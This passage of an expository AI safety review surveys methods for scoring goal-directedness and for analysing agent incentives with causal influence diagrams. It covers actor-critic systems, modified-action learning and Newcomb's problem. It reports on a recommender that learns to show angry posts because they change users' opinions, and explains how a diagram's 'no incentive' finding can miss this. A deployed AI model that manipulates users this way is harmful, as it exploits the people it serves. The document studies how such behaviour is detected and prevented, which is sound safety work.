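The paper also gives an algorithm for Markov decision processes, in which an agent makes a series of decisions and each new state depends only on the previous state and decision. The algorithm starts with a guess for β and works backwards from the last decision. At the last step, the value of a decision is its expected utility. At each earlier step t, the value of decision d in state s is

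$$Q_t(d, s) = E\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{t+1}(d', S_{t+1})\big) \,\middle|\, d, s\right].$$

The second term is a softened maximum, which is close to the value of the best next decision when β is large. The predicted policy chooses d with probability proportional to exp(βQ).

The algorithm then compares the average utility of the actual policy with that of the predicted one. It raises β if the actual policy does better, lowers β if it does worse, and repeats until the two averages match. This finds the best β because prediction accuracy has a single peak as β varies, and its slope at any β equals the difference between the two averages. If the modeller doesn't know the utility, a neural network can represent it, and the algorithm adjusts the network together with β. That search can stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

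The experiments use CliffWorld, a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares. The reward is 10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. In the first experiment, the policies take the best action except on a fraction ε of moves, which are random. The score for the true reward fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.20 at ε = 0.5 and 0.001 at ε = 0.8. The best utility the network found scored 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10 for the same policies.

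The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by lengthening the goal:

| Length of goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the network's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As more policies do well on a reward, doing well on it becomes weaker evidence of a goal, so the first score mostly falls. The network's score stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better. With one goal square, the network's score is lower than the true reward's, which shows that the lower bound can be too low.

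Computing these scores requires more than a log. The investigator doesn't have to interfere with the system, but must be able to run other policies in the environment, or have a model of it, to find out how much utility the system could have attained. This is trivial for the visible cheese, but may require a good simulator for a deployed system.

### A choice and its relay

A score for each variable suggests a way to find the decision, which is to pick the variable with the highest score. An added calculation, not from the paper, shows why this fails. Suppose the floor is icy, so that the mouse slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time. It then reaches the cheese with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. A modeller who leaves out the chosen step and treats the final position as a decision made in view of the cheese gets a score of

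$$0.65 \log 0.65 + 0.35 \log 0.35 + \log 2 \approx 0.05.$$

The chosen step still scores 0.19 because a larger β compensates for the ice, so the higher score correctly identifies the step. But without slipping, the position matches the step on every run and both score 0.19, so behaviour alone can't distinguish a choice from an effect that always matches it.

The result can be even worse if the modeller keeps the step in the model. The position then depends directly on the step but not on the cheese, so the modeller treats the position as a decision by something that sees only the step. Since the step points to the cheese 80% of the time, the best policy is to follow it. If there is no slipping, the position always follows the step and gets the maximum score.

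| | Chosen step | Position, with the step left out | Position, with the step included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips a quarter of the time | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Never slips | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The adaptation test could separate the two, because the mouse adapts to changes and the floor doesn't.

Similarly, the score may not identify what the mouse wants. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if a decision affects a target only through some intermediate variables, and nothing else connects them, the decision is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variables as towards the target. In the original example, where the mouse can't see the cheese, its choice affects the cheese only through its position. A mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for wanting cheese and 0.69 for wanting the right-hand square. The clockwork toy that can only turn right gets the same scores if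 the modeller lists "left" as an option.

An appendix to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares the score with the adaptation test. The score comes in degrees, needs no mechanism variables and is practical to compute. It also treats the utility as a hypothesis about the system. The modeller attaches a new utility node to "gets the cheese", whereas the adaptation test labels "gets the cheese" itself as the utility. The score's main drawback is that it may not hold under conditions other than those in which the behaviour occurred. Computing it on experimental data might help, but the investigator can't run experiments.

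More observation would not generally remove this drawback. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that knows the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have watched it. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and a second drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. Under one model the system might have learned, the first treatment then succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under another, the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%. Both models fit everything observers have seen, so observers can't tell which treatment the system will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when observers can rule out a decision. Roughly, observers must have often seen the condition that the change imposes.

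### Counterexamples

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their counterexamples alter the mouse scenario, and the proved properties answer some of them.

In one version there is no cheese, so every strategy is optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. The third property implies the opposite, since the score is 0. They reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The behaviours are equal, but a score of 0 means that none of them is goal-directed.

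Another version replaces the mouse with a stone that can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the third property may cover this case. The second property covers it too, because a stone has only one option and log 1 is 0.

They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the verdict depends on how the modeller formalises the story. The third property might not apply as stated, because the modeller could draw an arrow from the mouse's step to its fate. But the proof relies only on every policy having the same expected utility, so the score is still 0. The score could be positive if the utility depended on which side the mouse fell in from, but that would be a different goal.

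Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that approaches cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If these goals always coincide in the environment, they get the same score, and none of the three properties helps tell them apart. In CliffWorld, the optimal policy for a goal of four squares scored 18.9 for the reward it maximised and 35.4 for the network's utility, so an investigator who trusted the highest score would infer too narrow a goal. In the extreme case, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for "wanting" to take the actions it takes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* therefore warns against scoring a language model on its own text.

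Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each responding to the other. Their graph contains a loop, which influence diagrams don't allow, and they point out that game-theoretic solutions quickly require too much computation. The three properties concern a single agent, so they don't address this case. A modeller could still score one mouse by treating the other's observed behaviour as part of the environment and giving each round its own variables, which removes the loop. The score would then hold only as long as the other mouse behaved the same way.

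Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits a modelling framework, which is consistent with the view that agency depends on a frame. They don't object to using such scores as tools if the user states the assumptions. The objection about precision supports this conclusion, but the examples of the missing cheese, the stone and the black hole don't.

### Ability and willingness in language models

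A low score can mean that a system doesn't pursue a goal or that it is bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Let R be its average performance, R₀ the performance of random actions, and R* the performance it would reach by making full use of its abilities. They define its goal-directedness as

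$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0}.$$

For example, suppose random choices build a tower 15 cm high on average, a model could manage 17 cm, and it builds 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.6. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it builds as high as it can. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach might deal with the stone and the black hole, but in both cases the best the system can do is no better than acting at random, so the formula divides by zero.

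To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues split a task into parts and test each part separately. In one task, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then use the errors from that test to simulate 10,000 times which blocks a model with those errors would choose.

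They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

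Performance and goal-directedness differed in a task that required the models to plan two equal towers and build them despite random disturbances. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high for goal-directedness because they built as well as they had in a separate test of building alone. GPT-4o was nearly perfect in that test but no better than the others at the full task, so its score was lower. The models' ranking was roughly the same across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its tower-building, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

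The method assumes that a model understands how the parts fit together and tries at least as hard on a short test as on a long task. The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though they needed a hint on some tasks. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, and a model trained to keep its answers short may skip measurements for the sake of brevity.

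An agent's mistakes can also reveal a second goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square. When a key opened a door on the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up on 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It reached the goal on 98.9% of these runs, so its success rate alone would hardly have revealed the distraction.

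Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model. Rajcic and Søgaard had doubted that this would work. They had trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that read the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. Arghal and colleagues instead read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular grid. They used these to recover a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. With this map, an investigator can check whether a wrong move would have been right if the goal had been where the model represented it.

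## How a misplaced decision spoils an incentive analysis

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if that variable lies on a path from the agent's decision to a utility. A modeller who labels the wrong variable as the decision can therefore conclude that a system has no incentive to control a variable that it does steer. The same error can occur when the labels are right but the system contains a dependence that an influence diagram cannot represent. Kenton and colleagues found both problems in diagrams of machine learning systems and used the adaptation test to diagnose them.

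### An actor and its critic

Actor-critic methods are a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms with two components. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. Training moves the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, and moves the critic's estimates towards the rewards received.

In the simplest version there is only one step. The actor takes an action A, which affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The critic's output Q is a list with one estimate for each action, and Y is the entry for the action taken. The actor's score is Y itself. The critic's score is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the estimate is exactly right. The arrows are

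$$A \to S \to R \to W, \qquad A \to Y, \qquad Q \to Y \to W.$$

The model has no arrow from Q to A because the actor doesn't look up the estimates when it acts. The estimates have already shaped its policy during training.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned graphical incentive analysis in 2019 with an example that Kenton and colleagues retell. A modeller could reasonably label only the critic as an agent, since the actor just does what the critic's estimates recommend. The estimates, Q, are then the decision, W is the utility, and the actor's action, A, is a chance node. The only path from Q to W runs through Y and includes neither the state nor the reward, so the criterion finds no incentive to influence either one. But the system does influence both, because it is trained to find actions that lead to rewarding states.

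An experimenter can expose the mistake by changing which action pays. Jørgensen and colleagues write out the equations for two actions, 0 and 1, and two states with the same names. Action a leads to state 1 with probability $s_a$ and otherwise to state 0. A reward of 1 arrives with probability $r_0$ in state 0 and $r_1$ in state 1. The critic's best estimate for action a is then

$$Q(a) = (1 - s_a)\, r_0 + s_a\, r_1,$$

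and the actor takes the action with the higher estimate.

Suppose each action always leads to the state with the same number, and only state 0 gives a reward. The critic's estimates are (1, 0), and the actor takes action 0. If the experimenter moves the reward to state 1 and retrains both components, the estimates become (0, 1) and the actor switches to action 1. But if the experimenter moves the reward and holds the estimates at (1, 0), the actor keeps taking action 0, which no longer earns a reward.

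| Action that pays | Critic's estimates | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0), learned | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 1), learned | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0), held fixed | 0 |
| 0 | (0, 1), held fixed | 1 |

The actor's policy therefore responds to the critic's estimates, and it does not change with the reward if those estimates are held fixed. The critic's score depends only on its estimate for the action taken, so the second row assumes that the actor tries both actions during training. Otherwise the critic's estimate for the untried action could stay wrong, and the actor might never switch.

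The experimenter can also train the actor to seek low estimates instead of high ones. The actor then picks the other action, even if Y no longer affects the critic's score. If the actor's choice no longer affects Y, it has no reason to switch. These two results identify a terminal edge, so A is a decision and Y is its utility. By the same reasoning, Q is a decision and W is its utility. The corrected diagram has two agents, one of which the modeller mistakenly drew as a chance node.

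Correct labels don't settle the question about incentives, because the criterion covers diagrams with a single decision and this one has two. Applying it to each agent in turn gives the wrong answer again, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out. The actor's path to its own utility is the single arrow A → Y, and the critic's is Q → Y → W, so the criterion finds no incentive concerning the state for either agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the field needs a notion of incentive for several agents that captures the joint influence of actor and critic, but they don't supply one.

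### Drawing the two agents as one

Kenton and colleagues also offer a coarser diagram, A → S → R, which leaves out Q, Y and W. The action is the decision and the reward is the utility. The state now lies on the path between them, so the criterion correctly identifies an incentive on both the state and the reward. They say this diagram is also accurate, but they don't explain why a modeller is justified in using it.

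Jørgensen and colleagues supply the argument. Their condition for a valid simplification is that every change the coarse model can express must have the same consequences in both models. In the detailed model, the actor compares two estimates, each given by the critic's formula. Substituting the formula into the actor's rule makes the critic drop out:

$$\text{choose 1 if } (1 - s_1) r_0 + s_1 r_1 \geq (1 - s_0) r_0 + s_0 r_1.$$

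A single agent that maximises expected reward follows the same rule. The two models therefore agree on the action, the state and the reward, however the experimenter changes the probabilities. In the coarse model, the policy responds directly to the reward because that model contains no estimates to hold fixed.

In a reply to the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Leventov had reached a similar diagram by different reasoning. Leventov modelled a textbook actor-critic algorithm as one agent whose decision is the action, and treated the critic's estimates as part of the mechanism behind that decision. On this view, the critic is a step in forming the policy, so it doesn't need its own node.

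The coarse diagram is useful for predicting what the whole system will steer towards, but it has no variable for the critic's estimates, so predicting what happens if an intruder edits them requires the detailed diagram. The coarse diagram's predictions are also reliable only when the critic is accurate. Suppose that action 0 earns 0.6 on average and action 1 earns 0.5, but the critic estimates 0.7 for action 1. The actor takes action 1, while the coarse diagram predicts action 0. With a poor critic, the system pursues high estimates rather than high rewards, and the difference matters most in states where the critic's errors are large.

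Agents that work together can't always be merged in this way, even if they share a goal. In a counterexample by Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Once both have settled on 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick 1 for both, so the merged diagram gives a false prediction. The merged diagram would be valid if each agent chose on the assumption that the other would then adapt, because both would pick 1. Agents also don't need the same utility to be merged, since the actor and the critic have different utilities and can be drawn as one agent.

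In less clear cases, a modeller can test whether to merge several agents into one by checking how well the merged model predicts responses. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. They made pollution less attractive to some citizens and tested whether a model with one agent per country could predict the new pollution levels. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, the model's error was 89% lower when the median vote decided, but 9% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The usefulness of modelling a country as one agent therefore depends on how its citizens' preferences are combined.

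Merging variables also can't create an agent in any substantive sense if none of the mechanisms behind the merged variable responds to other mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues proved this, confirming part of Kenton and colleagues' expectation that simplifying a model would not change whether it contains any agent. The proof assumes that the simplification keeps all the different values of the variable's direct causes distinct, and that the detailed model can reproduce every setting of the simplified one.

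### A reward based on predicted clicks

In the actor-critic case, the modeller had overlooked a decision. A diagram can also mislead when every label is right, as with the recommender system that Everitt and colleagues analysed in 2021.

Everitt and colleagues proposed to keep the recommender from manipulating its users by rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, so that no path leads from the posts through the users' changed opinions to the score. They concluded that any change in opinions would then be irrelevant to the system's performance, but that the system would still have an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and so to show posts that people like.

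They said this conclusion holds only if the predictor estimates what the *original* user would click on, without including the effect of earlier posts. They suggested training the predictor on how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post individually. The diagram can't show whether the designers have followed this advice.

Suppose a site can show calm posts or angry ones, and new users click on 50% of calm posts and 30% of angry ones. Calm posts don't change users, but after a few weeks of angry posts, users click on 80% of the angry posts they see. One company trains its predictor on new users. It predicts click rates of 50% for calm posts and 30% for angry ones, so the company's recommender shows calm posts. Another company trains its predictor on the site's logs, in which most people who saw angry posts had been seeing them for weeks. It predicts 50% for calm posts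 and 80% for angry ones, so that company's recommender shows angry posts.

To test the two recommenders, an experimenter can change how people react. Suppose angry posts stop changing anyone's opinions, and both companies collect new data and retrain. The first recommender still shows calm posts. In the second company's new logs, users click on only 30% of angry posts, so its recommender switches to calm ones. If the experimenter changes people's reactions but keeps the second company's old predictor, its recommender doesn't switch. The second recommender therefore responds to the change through its predictor, just as the actor responded to the reward through the critic.

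Kenton and colleagues represent this by adding mechanism variables to the diagram. An arrow runs from the mechanism of the influenced opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks, and a second arrow runs from the mechanism of predicted clicks to the recommender's policy. They interpret the second recommender as influencing people in a goal-directed way, because it adapts to how its posts change people. Both companies have the same influence diagram, so its paths don't distinguish them.

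The theorem about incentives is still true. Once the second company has trained its predictor, the current user's opinions don't enter the score, so changing them would not change predicted clicks. By the formal definition, neither system has an instrumental control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this kind of incentive, which concerns whether an optimal policy would benefit or suffer from control over a variable, from an intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy. The designers were worried that the system would pick posts because they change people. The second recommender shows angry posts that it would not show if those posts didn't change people, so the finding of "no incentive" is correct but doesn't rule out what the designers were worried about.

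Leventov thought even this repair was incomplete. Using a fixed formula instead of a trained predictor removes the arrow into the mechanism of predicted clicks. But the formula still takes a model of the user as its input, and the system still learns that model. If the system learns it from people whom the posts have already changed, the influence returns through the model. Designers who want the first company's result have to check the data behind both the click predictions and the user model.

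### Removing the influence from the objective

Kenton and colleagues think a more careful procedure was probably intended in the 2021 analysis. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes that procedure in detail. The procedure is for parts of the world that the paper calls *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for them and easy to do harm by manipulating them. Political beliefs are one example.

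The designers pick a default action. They then score every other action by the reward it would bring if the delicate variable took the value it would have had under the default. Write Z for the delicate variable, a for an action and ā for the default. The score of a is

$$U_{a,\, Z_{\bar a}},$$

the utility when the agent does a but Z behaves as if it had done ā. In the example, let the default be calm posts. Angry posts then score 0.3, because that is how often people click on them while their opinions are still those of someone who has read calm posts. Calm posts score 0.5, so the system shows them. Changing how angry posts affect people makes no difference to either score, so a recommender trained in this way passes the test that the second company's failed.

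To compute the score, the designers must know what would have happened to people's opinions under a different action. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't reveal this for effects that take more than one step, so the designers need a causal model they trust. The trained system may also change opinions as a side effect of pursuing something else. If calm posts slowly made people lose interest in politics, the score would not reflect this. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate variable to be *stable*, so that such side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suspect that political beliefs are fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while being pulled in many directions, but they call proving stability an open challenge.

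### When to trust the graph

Kenton and colleagues draw a general rule from the recommender example. An analyst can trust conclusions about incentives drawn from a graph only if no chance or utility node has a mechanism that responds to another mechanism. Decision nodes are exempt because this kind of response is what makes a node a decision. The rule matches the extra condition the researchers needed to translate a mechanised graph into an influence diagram and back without losing arrows.

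Applying the rule would also have revealed the actor-critic mistake. In the diagram that labels only the critic, the actor is a chance node, but its mechanism responds to the critic's estimates. An analyst who checked for this would have found it even without knowing how to label the actor correctly.

A violation means that a missing path is no longer good evidence of safety. It doesn't prove that an unwanted incentive exists, because the responding mechanism may have nothing to do with the variable the analyst cares about. Kenton and colleagues say that the recommender example casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis and on work that applies it, including work by some of them. They suggest that future researchers might extend the method to dependent mechanisms.

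They also say the rule is often not unreasonable to assume, because causal modellers commonly take mechanisms to be independent. That argument is more convincing for the physics of an icy floor than for software. A trained component gets its behaviour from data, so its mechanism responds to whatever produced the data. The component therefore breaks the rule unless everything that produced the data lies outside the model. An analyst of a system with several trained parts should expect violations and look for them.

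### Chosen and executed actions

A learning algorithm, like a modeller, can misplace the decision by confusing two variables. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what happens when something alters an agent's actions before they take effect. For example, a damaged robot arm may not move as the policy directs, or compressing a policy to fit on limited hardware may introduce errors.

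They describe such cases with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition, a rule

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

that gives the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. In the ordinary process the rule returns the policy's own probabilities. In the modified version it can return anything, and it may depend on the whole policy, including what the policy would do in other states.

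In the usual diagram, each step has one action node, labeled as the decision, with arrows to the next state and the reward. This implies that whatever action the agent selects takes effect. In an invented example, an agent can first drink or abstain, and can then walk to a goal worth 10 or wander off and get nothing. Drinking gives a reward of 1, but half the time it makes the agent wander off later, whatever it selects. The true value of drinking is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and the value of abstaining is 10. If selected actions always took effect, as the diagram implies, drinking would be worth 1 + 10 = 11, and the best policy would be to drink.

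Q-learning, one of the best-known reinforcement learning algorithms, arrives at 11. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows when action a takes effect in state s. After each step it moves this estimate towards

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The example ignores the discount.

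The algorithm learns from a log of the actions that took effect. After drinking, the agent sometimes walks to the goal and sometimes wanders off. Walking always earns a reward of 10 when it takes effect, and wandering earns 0, so the algorithm estimates their values as 10 and 0. When the agent selects walking but wanders instead, the reward of 0 is counted against wandering. The algorithm then values the state after drinking by the best action available there, which is 10, and adds the 1 for the drink. It ignores the probability that drinking will keep the agent from carrying out the action it selects. Langlois and Everitt prove more generally that if every action takes effect in every state infinitely often during training, Q-learning ends up with the values that are correct for an environment without modifications.

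An experimenter can expose the problem by varying m, the probability that drinking spoils the later choice. The true value of drinking is 11 − 10m, so an agent that accounted for the modification would drink when m is below 0.1 and abstain when m is above 0.1. Q-learning drinks at every m below 1, because walking still takes effect often enough for the algorithm to learn its reward.

Langlois and Everitt compared Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy in a small grid with a bottle of whisky on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it earned a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaced the agent's own 90% of the time, and the random actions mostly led away from the goal. Sarsa resembles Q-learning but values the next state by one particular action instead of the best one. "Virtual" Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's policy, whether or not it takes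 effect, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the action that does take effect. The evolution strategy tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn more in total. The table also shows the value each algorithm would give to drinking in the invented example.

| Algorithm | How it values what follows | Value of drinking in the example | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | best available action | 11 | yes |
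| Virtual Sarsa | action the policy selects | 11 | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | action that takes effect | 6 | no |
| Evolution strategy | total reward of the whole policy | 6 | no |

Whether an agent drinks depends on whether its calculation includes the modification. Earlier researchers, who had seen Q-learning drink and Sarsa abstain, suspected that the difference arose because Sarsa learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning learns about the best one. But Virtual Sarsa drinks even though it also learns about the policy it is following.

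Empirical Sarsa takes only later modifications into account. Langlois and Everitt show this with a choice among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, in which the environment tends to carry out whichever option the policy is *least* likely to select. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always selected the best option and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy mostly selected the worst option and averaged 0.55. No later step reflected the modification, so empirical Sarsa could not account for it and did no better than Q-learning or the other version of Sarsa.

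Kenton and colleagues' corrected diagram has separate nodes for the selected action, D, and the executed action, X. At each step the agent sets D, which affects X, which affects the state. D is the decision and X is a chance node, like the mouse's choice and its position on the ice. The agent sees the state but not the modification to its action, and an optimising agent will adapt its policy to the mechanism of X.

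This diagram is right for the evolution strategy. Q-learning is harder to place, because its selected action isn't a decision by the adaptation test. A thought experiment that is in neither paper shows why. Suppose a coin determines which action takes effect, whatever the algorithm selects. The log still records a reward of 10 for walking to the goal, so the algorithm selects walking. If the experimenter moves the reward to wandering off, the algorithm selects that instead. Its selection keeps responding to the reward even though it no longer has any effect, whereas a decision should stop responding. The evolution strategy would have nothing to respond to, because every policy would earn the same reward.

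An analyst therefore has to distinguish two diagrams. The first describes how the world works, and in it the selected action comes before the executed one. The second describes the problem that training solves. For Q-learning, this is the usual diagram with a single action node, which misdescribes the world but correctly predicts that the algorithm will drink. Langlois and Everitt use influence diagrams in this second sense, and note that the structure a learning algorithm optimises may differ from the one that generates its data.

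Engineers can sometimes make the two agree by changing the log to record the action that the agent selected. The failures after drinking then count against walking, whose estimated value falls to 5. This makes drinking worth 6, so Q-learning abstains. This works only when the modification is determined by the state and what the policy does there. If it depends on what the policy would do in other states, a record of single actions cannot capture it.

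### Reviewing a diagram

Someone who has to rely on an incentive analysis can check the diagram before looking for paths in it:

1. List every component that somebody trained or tuned. If the diagram shows one of them as a chance node, find out whether its behaviour would have been different had its effects been different.
2. For each decision, name a change in its effects that should alter the policy. Then check that the policy would stop responding if the choice had no effects.
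3. For each utility, imagine cutting it off from everything it affects. If the agent would no longer care about it, it is only a means to something further along.
4. For each chance and utility node, ask which data or people determined how it behaves. If a change elsewhere in the model would have altered it, add that arrow between the mechanisms and don't treat a missing path as evidence of safety.
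5. If anything can alter an action before it takes effect, draw the selected and executed actions separately, and find out which of them the training data record.
6. If there are several agents, don't clear them one at a time. Look for a coarser diagram that predicts the same responses, and check what the group as a whole has reason to influence.
7. Write down whether each imagined change comes before or after training, since a recommender with a frozen predictor can look harmless when the process that trained it isn't.

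## Act, disposition or computation when others can predict the agent

In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the environment tended to carry out the option the agent's policy was least likely to select. An algorithm that chose a whole policy did better than algorithms that chose one action at a time. Philosophers have argued about a simpler case of this kind, Newcomb's problem, since Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

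An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if she predicted two-boxing.

The two sides can agree that something about the agent, such as how it reasons, caused both the prediction and the choice. They can also agree that the prediction determined what is in the opaque box and that the choice can't change it. They can still disagree about what to do, because the causal graph doesn't specify which variable to treat as under the agent's control.

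Suppose the agent controls its act, and let q be the probability that the opaque box is full. Intervening on the act leaves q unchanged, so one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q dollars on average and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars whatever the predictor predicted. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the act with the best effects, so it should two-box.

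Now suppose the agent controls the disposition that the predictor read. An agent disposed to one-box gets the $1 million 99% of the time, averaging $990,000. An agent disposed to two-box always gets the $1,000 but gets the $1 million only when the predictor is wrong, averaging $11,000.

*Evidential decision theory*, under which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, gives the same two figures, because taking one box is good evidence that the box was full. But following the evidence differs from controlling a disposition, as an example in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) shows. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it fatal lung cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is harmless and worth 1,000, while escaping cancer is worth 1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smoked and nobody else did, smokers would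 average 11,000 and non-smokers 990,000, as in Newcomb's problem. Under the usual form of evidential decision theory, an agent should therefore not smoke. But neither smoking nor a disposition to smoke affects the lesion, so an agent that considers what it can control should smoke.

### Whether a choice is an intervention

Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced. Both sides could evaluate an option by what the agent should expect after learning that it had chosen that option. They differ over whether the agent learns only that an event happened or also that an intervention brought it about. In a passage that Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, they say that causal decision theorists take deciding to be an intervention and evidential decision theorists don't.

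Healthy grass is evidence that the lawn sprinkler was on, unless somebody transplanted the grass. Similarly, an agent's choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box if it comes from the disposition the predictor read, and the agent should then one-box. If the choice comes from a source independent of what she read, it is not evidence about the box's contents, and the agent should two-box.

The proposal makes a dispute about rationality depend on where choices come from. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (Schwarz, 2017) objects that there may be no intervention to consider. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines its choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because her evidence about the disposition is imperfect. The choice then has no source independent of the disposition, yet a robot in this position still has a decision to make. In other cases,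 the act may be independent of the disposition only because of something the agent doesn't control, such as random electrical fluctuations in its muscles.

Another problem is that two causally unconnected events can be evidence for each other when the agent is unsure of the probabilities. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (Stern, 2026) gives the example of two forecasters, one of whom is right. Both treat rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai as independent, but Jim gives each a probability of 0.8 and Kim gives each 0.4. Someone who trusts them equally starts with a probability of 0.6 for bad air. Seeing rain in New Orleans raises the probability that Jim is right from 1/2 to 2/3, and so raises the probability of bad air to about 0.67. An intervention and the contents of a box could be evidence for each other in the same way.

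Stern's remedy requires an agent making a genuine choice to be certain of its chances of choosing each option. Its choice then can't favour one hypothesis about the world over another. Stern considers a stronger requirement, that every option have the same chance, for cases where the agent already knows something about the effects of its choice. Stern accepts that some readers will find these conditions too demanding, and says their complaint could become a new argument against causal decision theory.

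In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern argues that an agent facing Newcomb's problem should sometimes be unsure whether it is intervening. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains 979,000 dollars if the choice isn't an intervention and loses 1,000 if it is. An agent that weights these two possibilities by its confidence in each would have to be about 99.9% sure that it was intervening before two-boxing became the better choice.

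Schwarz suggested that, instead of using interventions, the agent can treat "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as two causal hypotheses and keep its confidence in each fixed while it compares options. Two-boxing then yields 1,000 dollars more under either hypothesis. In a later post, *IDT again*, he reported that Stern had convinced him this was not so easy.

### A decision made before the prediction

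In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that even a causal decision theorist should one-box. Most diagrams use the same node for deciding and acting. Spohn adds a separate node for the agent's decision state, which consists of its beliefs, its desires and the intention they lead to. If this state causes both the act and the prediction, deciding to one-box causes the box to be full, so causal decision theory recommends one-boxing.

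He first makes the point with a puzzle invented by Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers 10,000 dollars to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of illness. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether the person drinks. People who leave the decision until noon will have no reason to drink then, so they can't form the intention. Those who decide before midnight to drink, and refuse to reconsider, get the money and then drink the toxin.

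If a modeller removes the decision state from the graph, Spohn's method leaves an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. Removing the state changes what the remaining arrows mean, as leaving out the blueprint did in the thermometer diagrams. This arrow now means that the act and the prediction had a common cause which the graph no longer includes, and doesn't imply that the act changes the past.

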